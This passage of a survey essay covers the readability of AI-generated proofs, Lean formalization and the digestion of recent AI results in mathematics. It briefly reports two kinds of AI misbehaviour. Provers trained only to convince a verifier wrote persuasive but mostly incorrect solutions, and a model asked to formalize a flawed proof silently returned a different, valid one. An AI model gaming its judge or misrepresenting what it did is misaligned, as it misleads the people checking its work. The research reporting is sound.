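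Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training and far more often correct, but still less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in correctness the "legibility tax". The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

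This result is important because writing for a weak model also helped people. But the contractors only had to decide whether a solution was correct, which tests legibility but not whether they learned anything. Grade-school problems also have known answers and need little explanation, while the reader of a research paper may spend a week looking for its main idea.

### Later work on legibility

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that one model needn't both solve a problem and explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) put this into practice in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a separate "translator" to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it. They penalized the translator for changing the answer.

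On grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method got 22.3%, but they caution that it had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of its poor result. All of their models were small and old. They also had no human readers, so they could say only that the translated solutions generally looked shorter and better organized.

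Other researchers have tried to measure legibility without training for it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues used an AI judge to estimate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead cut off a strong model's reasoning at various points and had a weak model try to finish the problem. They call the weak model's success rate, averaged over all the cuts, "transfer utility" and measured it for about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models.

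Accurate models tended to do slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, came 11th, although Kimi K2 Thinking was also among the most accurate and came first. Shorter reasoning wasn't necessarily more helpful. Gemma 3 12B wrote 686 tokens (word fragments) on average and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and came second. Weak models apparently benefit from intermediate steps that strong ones can skip, and the same may be true of students. But Roytburg and colleagues tested only models, and they used working notes instead of finished proofs.

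### Repairing research proofs

Kim and Lee's division of labor resembles what many mathematicians now do by hand. According to Jiang and colleagues, the mathematician Martin Hairer recommends trying to break an AI-assisted argument, tracing its sources and rewriting it in one's own words. This probably produces better papers than any automatic method, but it takes time that mathematicians are already short of. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved describes spending so long working through the proof that other work fell behind. The researcher wasn't sure that doing so had added much intuition. A colleague already had a collection of AI proofs waiting to be properly written up.

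Having an AI system do the rewriting is less reliable, as Alpöge found with his Riemann proof. Putting the model in a harness doesn't guarantee good exposition, since ProofCouncil's was often poor in First Proof's third batch. A harness can include a separate exposition step, and Li and colleagues suggest one that favors proofs based on established theorems, but they have not yet tried it.

Publishing the prompts and the model's reasoning would recover at least some of the false starts. In *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean community's message board, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025) argued over how much to publish. Tao wrote that the intermediate attempts of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, were in some ways more interesting than its final results, and that he hoped to share some of them. Eric Vergo thought that AI could eventually preserve failed attempts better than people do,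 because a computer can save every one while chalkboards get erased.

Timothy Chow replied that a complete record can clutter a paper and make it harder to understand. Niels Voss compared including everything to publishing one's entire search history. They have a point, since the remark about pairing neighbors was useful because somebody selected it. A company's summary of a model's hidden reasoning is shorter, but readers can't check it against what the model did. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of their study for that reason. People in the thread gave opinions about which records would help, but nobody reported an experiment on readers.

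*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports a lab test of a different remedy, software that links a written proof to a Lean version so readers can see a step worked out on a concrete example or trace which earlier steps it depends on. Participants wrote descriptions of proofs, and an instructor preferred the descriptions by people who had used the software over those by people who had used a chatbot. This is a better test than asking whether a text seemed clear, because participants had to explain the proof themselves. However, the result depends on the instructor's preference, and it doesn't show that the software would help a specialist with a long research proof.

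### What programmers do with unreadable code

Programmers often have to work with code that runs correctly but that nobody understands. They use the term "technical debt" for the extra work such code causes later, and *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) applies the term to AI proofs. Cohn argues that people can't separate useful answers from understanding, because without understanding they don't know what to ask next.

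Some of the programmers' methods carry over to proofs. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) draws on his doctoral work in the 1980s, when he studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. He also built a system that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each with a call to a named subroutine. He suggests doing the same for proofs and judging them by their length once they can use a shared library of definitions and theorems. The habit that Li and colleagues found, repeatedly rebuilding known theorems from definitions, makes a proof needlessly long by this standard.

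Proof-Refactor does something similar for Lean proofs. It finds fragments that could stand alone, turns them into helper lemmas, proves these and repairs the original proof. It improved the structure, readability and reuse of existing mathematics in AI-written proofs of problems from the Putnam, an American university contest. A good explanation is easier to write when the argument already has sensible parts, though readable Lean code isn't itself a readable explanation.

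Length is an imperfect measure of readability. Petrov and colleagues note that an expert may prefer the most compressed proof while a novice needs the detail, and a proof can be short because it leaves out the reason for its main step. Cleaning up proofs one at a time also misses problems with the definitions they share. Joseph Myers wrote in the Lean thread that an AI system might tidy a thousand proofs without pointing out that the same badly chosen definition makes them all awkward. A person maintaining the library would probably get annoyed and change the definition.

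Think-aloud studies might be the most useful method to borrow. Recording mathematicians as they read an AI proof and explain their thinking aloud would show where they get stuck, which an exposition score does not.

### How fast could the writing improve?

There are good reasons to expect rapid progress. Tao expects considerable improvement even though he considers exposition a "fuzzier" target than correctness. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, reports improvements that are perhaps clearest in the writing's clarity and organization. In Petrov and colleagues' tests, the most accurate models also led on four of the five measures of quality, although accuracy and quality were only weakly related overall. If Kim and Lee's result holds for larger models, developers can make proofs clearer without sacrificing correctness.

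*An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argued the opposite in March, predicting that explaining a proof well would be much harder for AI than autoformalization, because the writer has to understand both the mathematical context and the audience. Autoformalization became reliable within months. The exposition scores in October suggest that the prediction about explanation was at least partly right, though only seven months had passed.

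Optimization can also go wrong. Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for correctness. Against the weaker verifiers, these provers learned to write convincing solutions, fewer than 20% of which were correct. A model trained to please a judge of exposition could likewise learn to write proofs that seem clear but teach very little. In the prover–verifier game, researchers can use an answer key to catch the verifier's mistakes, but no such key exists for whether a reader has understood a proof.

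The faults that a rubric can list, such as undefined notation, missing citations and the lack of an overview, will therefore probably disappear first. It is harder to reward a model for deciding which step a particular reader needs explained. One option is to give the proof to a weaker model and test whether it can solve a related problem, which is close to what Roytburg and colleagues measured. It is unclear whether a proof that helps a weak model would also help a mathematician. In 2024, the contractors did benefit from solutions written for a small verifier, but they were checking grade-school arithmetic.

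## Does a computer-checked proof help a human reader?

Many AI proofs now come with a version in Lean, so a reader can know that a theorem is true before reading the argument. This saves a long search for errors, but the Lean version may do little to help someone who wants to learn from the proof or reuse part of it.

### How Lean checks a proof

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements. Each must be an axiom or a statement $B$ that follows from two earlier ones, $A$ and "if $A$, then $B$". Nesterov (2026) remarks in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians adopted this definition but have never written their papers that way.

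Lean works similarly. Every statement is a type, like the types "whole number" and "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if $A$, then $B$", for example, is a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$. A small program called the kernel checks that each part of the finished object has the right type.

People rarely build these objects by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that search for the next stretch of the proof. A tactic may have bugs and an AI system may write nonsense, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so neither can get a false theorem accepted. Users still have to check that the code doesn't add an axiom of its own or contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean accept a file with a missing proof. Other programs search for both. The kernel could also have a bug, so it is worth running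 an important proof through several checkers, as the volunteers did with the Riemann hypothesis.

Here is a clear Lean proof that $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ for all real numbers $a$ and $b$:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have square : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have expand : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith
```

The top line is the theorem. The next two lines record that $(a-b)^2$ is never negative and multiply it out, and the tactic `linarith` moves $2ab$ to the other side. Someone who has never seen Lean can nearly follow it. This proof of the same theorem is much harder to follow:

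```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  rcases le_total a b with h | h
  · nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr h) (sub_nonneg.mpr h)]
  · nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.mpr h) (sub_nonneg.mpr h)]
```

The proof treats $a \le b$ and $b \le a$ as separate cases, which is pointless because the square is nonnegative either way. In each case, `nlinarith` finds a combination of facts that works but doesn't display it. The kernel accepts both proofs because it checks only whether they are valid.

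### Is it the right statement?

The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem's statement means what the author intended. Jason Rute gave an example in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025), a thread on the Lean message board. If a proof needs the fact that $1/2 < 1$ and someone types `1/2 < 1` without specifying the kind of number, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, whose division rounds down, so the checked theorem is $0 < 1$.

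*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes a worse case. An early formalization of quadratic reciprocity in another proof language, Isabelle, defined "prime" so that no number was prime. The theorem was then trivially true, because any claim holds for every member of an empty set. Formalizers guard against this by testing their definitions on familiar cases. Trying to prove that 7 is prime would have exposed the problem.

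AI systems still make mistakes when they write formal statements. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all of its formal statements compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful to the originals. In May, Meta released formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, and Quanta Magazine reported that these versions were full of errors. But experts were satisfied with Anthropic's Fermat proof in September and with Axiom's work in November, which included the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. A reader who cares only about the final theorem needs to check only its statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually a tiny part of the code.

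### Is it the same proof?

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true theorem, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The bad proof factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where $p$ equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original was fine.

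Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written proof controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m + 4$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses $m + 5$. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written estimate is false, and the main theorem doesn't depend on it if the Lean proof takes a different route. But a mathematician who wanted to use the sharper estimate would have to check it by hand.

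### The sphere-packing dispute

The best-known argument about what formal proofs are for began with Maryna Viazovska's 2016 sphere-packing theorem, which nobody doubted. She proved that the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions is a regular arrangement called the $E_8$ lattice, which fills $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25%. She received a Fields Medal in 2022.

Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, wanted to learn this mathematics from Viazovska by formalizing it, according to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. They started in early 2024 with a blueprint, a detailed written plan that breaks the proof into small steps, and other mathematicians and students joined them. In late 2025 the startup Math, Inc. used its AI agent, Gauss, to fill 30 gaps in the project. The company then went quiet until January 30, 2026, when its chief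 executive met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and told him that Gauss had finished formalizing the proof for dimension 8.

Gauss took five days to finish the 8-dimensional proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a cleanup pass cut it to 60,000. Gauss then spent two weeks on the 24-dimensional case, working from the published paper. *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (Math, Inc., 2026) puts the total at about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000. It also gives the team's estimate that dimension 8 alone would have taken them another six months.

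The team checked that Gauss hadn't altered their definitions or added axioms, and the proof was sound. But Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because the participants had wanted to understand Viazovska's results better and to build a library for later work. Avigad, who supervises Hariharan's doctorate, reports that they also feared the company would declare the project finished. Nobody would then have much incentive to clean up the code, and the early-career researchers who had laid the groundwork would lose the credit. The team had set aside part of the project for a student's undergraduate thesis.

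In the message board thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Lean users asked how much people had helped Gauss. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. replied that the company had asked for some software upgrades but given no mathematical hints. He would not share the history of Gauss's work, so nobody outside the company could examine its false starts. Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, used another AI tool to list the new definitions. It found 161, mostly trivial and almost none with supporting lemmas. One was a narrower version of something already in the shared library.

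Patrick Massot, an experienced Lean user, was much angrier. In a comment reproduced in *AI and formalization* (Baez, 2026), he predicted that AI companies would turn the field into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects. John Baez himself suggested that influential mathematicians should keep rewarding people who pursue understanding. Bessis extends this concern to the whole profession.

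Math, Inc. credited the team in its announcement and promised to help make the code maintainable. Poiroux told Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that in the excitement they hadn't fully considered the consequences and would be more careful in future. The company also had a reasonable mathematical case. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious* argued that the code gives more certainty than any team of referees could. This certainty would have mattered more for a proof like Helfgott's, which people had trouble checking, than for one that experts had already accepted.

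### Why good code is hard to get

Lean users keep most of their shared work in Mathlib, a library of about two million lines that more than 600 people have written since 2017. Its reviewers want a theorem in a general form, so that others can use it in situations the author didn't have in mind. They also want each important definition to come with basic lemmas. One such lemma is that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, and people can cite it without looking up how Mathlib defines a prime.

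Gauss's code met few of these standards. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated arguments that a person would have turned into a lemma, and separate proofs of facts as trivial as $4 = 2 + 2$. Long proofs take longer to compile and are harder to repair when Lean or Mathlib changes. The team concluded that generating the proof had been easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. In April they were still working out how closely the proof followed the intended argument.

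Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked whether such standards still matter. In *sloplib* (Buzzard, 2026), he imagined a separate library in which AI systems write and maintain poor code, with proofs ten times as long as an expert's. His reason was that Mathlib grows so slowly that people can't yet state many research problems in it. Joseph Myers replied that the factor of ten might apply at every level of an argument, which would make a proof with $n$ levels $10^n$ times as long. Others worried about the cost of running the library, or that people would stop contributing to Mathlib once a bad version of their topic existed elsewhere.

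Seven months later, Anthropic's Fermat proof showed that AI agents could manage 13 million lines of code, more than six times the size of Mathlib, without the project failing. Bloated code is harder for people to build on, and two recent studies measured what they would have to work with.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. An author can shorten a proof by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's, the intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them. These are signs of poor organization in OpenAI's proofs, but Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its reviewers have already sent much of its code back for improvement. Aryal also found that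 OpenAI's proofs were longer mainly because they relied more on automatic tactics.

In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied how the code gets written by replaying the history of nine human projects and repeatedly asking AI agents to take the next step. Between 59% and 92% of the definitions that the agents modified contained a "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing proof), compared with 19% for people. People were 8 to 86 times as likely to delete a definition. A person may leave a gap on purpose while deciding how the argument should go, but the agents mostly filled the gaps. The models were from early 2026 or before, and their instructions didn't mention tidying up, so a better prompt might have changed the result.

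### Making a checked proof easier to read

Lean makes a proof much easier to simplify, because a program can delete a step or try a shorter argument, and the kernel will reject the change if the result no longer proves the theorem. With a written proof, a referee would have to check each change. David Renshaw ran a simple tool of this kind on an earlier Gauss project, a version of the prime number theorem, and immediately found a duplicated lemma and two others that followed trivially from results in the library.

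Shorter isn't always clearer, though. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, cleaned up several AI proofs of contest problems by hand. One concerned the real numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$\sqrt{3-x} - \sqrt{x+1} > \tfrac12.$$

Her version is built around one inequality, $\sqrt{x+1} < \tfrac74 - 2x$, which comes from moving $\sqrt{x+1}$ to the right-hand side, squaring and cancelling. Squaring again gives the upper limit $x < 1 - \sqrt{31}/8$. In another AI solution, much of the code was unnecessary because a standard tactic could have done the same work directly.

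Heather Macbeth prefers proofs with few steps, each handled by a standard algorithm whose purpose the reader knows. An Olympiad problem from 1983 asks for a proof that, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the sides of a triangle,

$$a^2b(a-b) + b^2c(b-c) + c^2a(c-a) \ge 0.$$

Let $u = b+c-a$, $v = c+a-b$ and $w = a+b-c$. Her solution amounts to the fact that twice the left-hand side equals

$$uv(b-c)^2 + vw(c-a)^2 + wu(a-b)^2.$$

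Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so $u$, $v$ and $w$ are positive and every term is nonnegative. Lean can confirm the algebra. The proof is easy to check, and the reader sees where it uses the triangle. But neither Lean nor the short proof shows how anyone would think of the expression.

Machine simplification can also make a proof easier for the machine rather than for the reader. In Chen and colleagues' work, an argument might need a number $C$ at least as large as two nonnegative numbers $A$ and $B$. The obvious choice is the larger of the two, but their agent chose $A + B + 1$ because Lean's tactics for linear inequalities could then do the rest. This saves a step, but a person might wonder why the 1 is there.

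Perhaps the best use of a formal proof is to let the written proof leave out some of the detail. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University suggested in the thread by Buzzard and colleagues that authors formalize their most delicate arguments, so that the text can concentrate on the high-level ideas. This would particularly help AI papers, which tend to bury the main idea under routine detail that could go into the Lean file. A reader who doubted a step could look it up there and see exactly what it assumes. Formal code usually has many entries to consult. DeDeo and Duede counted about 1,362 declarations in the human-written sphere-packing code, compared with roughly a hundred theorems, formulas and definitions in Viazovska's paper.

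There is little direct evidence that a computer-checked proof helps readers. The *Explorable Proofs* experiment is encouraging, but it tested special software built on Lean, and the autoformalization projects have mostly reported lines of code, running times and success rates. The clearest benefits so far have gone to people who wrote formal proofs themselves. Hariharan learned Viazovska's mathematics by doing so, and nobody gets the same education from code that Gauss wrote in five days. Renshaw suggested that the project's leaders could recover some of that education by writing expert commentary on Gauss's proof, as chess players did with the games of the AI program AlphaZero.

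## What does it take for people to digest an AI-generated result?

A few famous AI results have received the kind of expert commentary that Renshaw wanted for Gauss's code. Mathematicians have analyzed in detail a construction in geometry, a counterexample in algebra and a method for multiplying matrices, and several recorded how much AI helped. Most AI results get no such attention, so these cases aren't typical. The problems had been famous for decades and drew leading experts almost immediately.

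### Points at distance one

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ pairs, since each point away from the edge has four nearest neighbors. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance became the unit. Because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, each point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, which gives about $8n$ pairs. Multiplying 65 by 17, another suitable prime, doubles the number of points at the chosen distance from 16 to 32.

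But longer steps need a larger grid, and the best choice gives about $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. This exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this must always happen, and most experts agreed.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, checked the proof and published a shorter one in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Scientific American reports that OpenAI solicited the paper. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, but people then improved the text using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, found the proof "quite well written up", but his comment is weak evidence of how the model writes unaided because of this editing.

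#### The construction

Erdős used one number system and more and more primes, while the AI model fixed a set of primes and used larger and larger number systems. In Erdős's system, the grid points are the numbers $a + bi$, and the prime 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$. Choosing one factor from each such pair puts many grid points on the same circle. In a suitable larger system, a single prime can split into $f$ pairs, which gives at least $2^f$ choices.

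The numbers in the larger system form a lattice (a regular arrangement of points) in a space with $f$ complex coordinates. Many of the choices give steps of length 1 in every coordinate. Projecting part of the lattice onto one coordinate gives points in the ordinary plane, and the steps between them still have length 1.

Not every choice gives a usable step, and the lattice can thin out as $f$ grows. A theorem from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies number systems in which each extra dimension costs only a fixed factor. Suppose the set then has $n = C^f$ points, and each point has on average $B^f$ others at distance 1, with $B > 1$. The number of pairs is

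$$\tfrac12\, n B^f = \tfrac12\, n^{1 + \log B/\log C}.$$

The exponent doesn't depend on $f$, so it stays above 1 however large $n$ becomes.

#### What the mathematicians changed

The model's proof used several primes, each only once, and had to balance the number of primes against how much the lattice thinned. After reading it, Will Sawin realized that a single prime is enough if its factors can appear many times. The shorter proof uses the prime 101. The original argument was correct, but Alon and colleagues call it "unnecessarily subtle" at this step.

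The shorter proof gives a tiny improvement, an exponent of about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$. With that exponent, $n$ would need about $5 \times 10^{36}$ digits before the formula reached $2n$, which the plain grid already gives. In his own paper, Sawin then sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014114. Computational Complexity noted on May 24 that his paper is about as long as OpenAI's and longer than the simplified version.

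Sawin also explained why experts had missed the construction. In any one fixed system of this kind, the natural calculation gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample, but only with number systems of limited size, because growing ones seemed too hard to control. Sawin then examined two related problems, one about the number of different distances and one about points in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to using the same method on either.

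Gowers said he lacked the background to assess the number theory in detail. But if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. In his view, no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Tsimerman would have accepted it for any journal.

Gowers also suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin added a third, to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small, but he doubted that it would reduce the rest to an exercise. Writing such a list is also a good test of whether someone has digested the proof, because it requires knowing which steps matter.

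Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. The companion paper supplies much of this history, including the use of similar number systems to pack spheres and design codes. Wood also believed that the experts who studied the AI's counterexample could have found it themselves in the same amount of time, if they'd had a reason to look.

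### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, computed from the derivatives of these formulas, measures how the map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that such a map also sends distant points to different places, and that another polynomial map reverses it.

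On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. The formulas for the map fit on three lines, and a reader can calculate that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and that three different points go to $(-1/4, 0, 0)$. A Lean formalization appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently checks the map in Isabelle. The two-variable case remains open.

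According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes the map as Alpöge's discovery using Fable 5. The AI evidently did essential work, but these credits don't establish that it found the map without guidance.

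The map was easy to check, but it was hard to see why it worked. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, and the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao tried to remove as much of this mystery as he could in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog the next day. Others had already found a geometric explanation, which he rewrote using little algebraic geometry.

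#### Multiplying a line by a quadratic

The explanation starts from an ordinary operation, multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic polynomial $Q$ to get a cubic. Consider

$$z^2w - \tfrac14 w^3 = w\,\bigl(z - \tfrac12 w\bigr)\bigl(z + \tfrac12 w\bigr).$$

Any of the three factors on the right could be $L$, with the product of the other two as $Q$. Three different pairs $(L, Q)$ therefore give the same cubic, so the product doesn't determine the pair.

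It is enough to know the pair approximately. Changing $L$ and $Q$ slightly moves their roots only slightly, so as long as $L$ and $Q$ have no root in common, we can still tell which root of the new cubic belongs to $L$. The roots don't fully determine the pair, though, because doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ leaves the product unchanged. Tao imposes a single equation on the coefficients that rules out both common roots and this rescaling. Then no two nearby pairs have the same product, but distant pairs still can, which contradicts the conjecture.

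But the conjecture is about maps on three-dimensional complex space, and the allowed pairs form a four-dimensional curved shape. Tao keeps only the pairs whose product has coefficient 1 on $z^2w$. He then finds new coordinates in which the remaining shape is ordinary three-dimensional space. In these coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes. The three points that the map sends to $(-1/4, 0, 0)$ are the three ways of splitting the cubic above.

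Tao verified the change of coordinates by calculation but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason why it exists. That is still surprising, but much less so than 1,300 unexplained cancellations. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, which explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. Tao's derivation produces the coefficients as well.

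Tens of papers building on the example appeared within a week, many of them written with AI, according to *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), an essay opposing any use of AI in mathematics. Weinreich also dismisses Tao's post as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao says only that he discussed various aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

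### A faster way to multiply matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying a $p \times q$ matrix by a $q \times r$ matrix in the usual way takes $pqr$ multiplications, so two $n \times n$ matrices take $n^3$. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that the 2-by-2 case needs all eight, as Quanta Magazine recounted in 2021, and found a way to do it with seven. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is roughly the smallest power of $n$ that any method can achieve for large matrices. If some trick replaces $V$ ordinary multiplications with $R$, then

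$$V^{\omega/3} \le R.$$

With $V = 8$ and $R = 7$, this gives $\omega \le \log_2 7$, or about 2.81.

By August 2026, researchers had lowered the bound on $\omega$ to about 2.371. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof that $\omega \le 9/4$, along with a Lean version. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, describes the proof as a 13-page nonconstructive argument, meaning that it shows fast methods exist without writing one down.

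#### Finding the main idea

Baitian Li of Columbia University traced the advance to a difficulty specialists had known about for decades. In 1987 Strassen studied a pair of small matrix products that share their outputs. Each takes $q$ ordinary multiplications, but together they take only about $q + 1$ when repeated many times. If they could be fused into a single product with $V = 2q$, then $(2q)^{\omega/3} \le q + 1$, and taking $q = 3$ would give $\omega < 2.322$. But the labels that act as rows in one product act as columns in the other, so the two can't be fused directly. Strassen had to throw away much of the structure and got a bound of only 2.479.

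Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, shows that OpenAI's preprints contain a general way to fuse such products, which Li calls the "untwisting lemma". Its overhead becomes negligible over many repetitions. Applied to Strassen's 1987 example, the lemma immediately gives a bound of 2.322, which beats every bound from before OpenAI's preprints. OpenAI reached 9/4 by using polynomial multiplication in place of Strassen's example. A specialist who reads Li's version can see which part is new and try it elsewhere.

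Li also applied the lemma to a different question. In 2013, Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans studied computations with the same pattern of terms as matrix multiplication but with arbitrary nonzero coefficients. They could only partly relate the exponent for these computations to $\omega$. Li used the lemma to prove in less than a page that the two exponents are equal.

#### New versions of the proof

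On October 7, three groups, one of which included Jeroen Zuiddam, released Lean proofs that extended the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with the usual rules of addition, multiplication and division. Two weeks later, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gave a full exposition and also covered rectangular matrices, following work by Przemysław Uznański. Multiplying an $n^2 \times n$ matrix by an $n \times n^2$ matrix takes barely more than $n^4$ operations, which is close to the minimum because the product has $n^4$ entries.

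Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients under its rules can give an exponent below 9/4. So in October, anyone hoping to improve the bound had to find a new ingredient.

Rafael Pass wanted an actual algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026), posted on October 30, constructs one whose exponent is as close to 9/4 as desired. Its hidden constants are too large for anyone to run it, but a reader can follow how it packs many polynomial products into fewer. The Lean version has about 3,600 lines, while OpenAI's has 20,700, including some general-purpose code. An AI tool wrote Pass's version in a single run, and Pass had not independently checked that it matched the paper.

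*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, November 9, 2026) gives another simplified proof. It replaces the abstract theory in OpenAI's argument with a variant of a tool that researchers in the field have used since 1990. It also lists seven other papers that had simplified or extended OpenAI's result in the five weeks after that result's release.

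### Would a human result have needed less?

Nobody had to repair the mathematics in any of these results. The mathematicians mostly identified the main idea, removed complications, credited earlier work and worked out how far the method could go. Thurston did much of this for his own theorems, so a good human author would have saved the mathematicians some of the effort.

AI also helped with this work. ChatGPT found a convenient reference for the unit-distance paper. Amanov and colleagues used language models to understand OpenAI's proofs and find generalizations, then made the choices about writing and exposition themselves. Pass says the main ideas are his, but that he used Codex to write and revise most of the text through detailed and repeated prompts. The short time between each result and its explanation therefore doesn't show how fast people could have digested the result without AI.

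Mathematicians also simplify famous human proofs. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that $n$ points have at most about $n^{4/3}$ pairs at distance 1. In 1997, László Székely published the proof that Alon considers the shortest and most elegant. Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, was only a few pages long, but within weeks Donald Knuth condensed its main argument to a single page. Litt compares the unit-distance proof to Huang's, as a short, clever answer to a well-known question.

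Gowers suspects that experts would need a much longer list of hints to reconstruct Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of Erdős's related problem about the number of different distances than to reconstruct the AI's proof. If he is right, the AI's proof was easier to digest than a similarly famous human one. On this evidence, an equally important human result needs about as much simplification as an AI result but less investigation, because its author can explain where the idea came from and which papers it relied on.

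The unit-distance team could read the model's chain of thought, the text it generated while working on the problem, as a partial substitute for an author. At one point the model wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." But the team couldn't tell why it had chosen a more awkward family of number systems than it needed, and found only a remark about "nuisances" in the simpler one.

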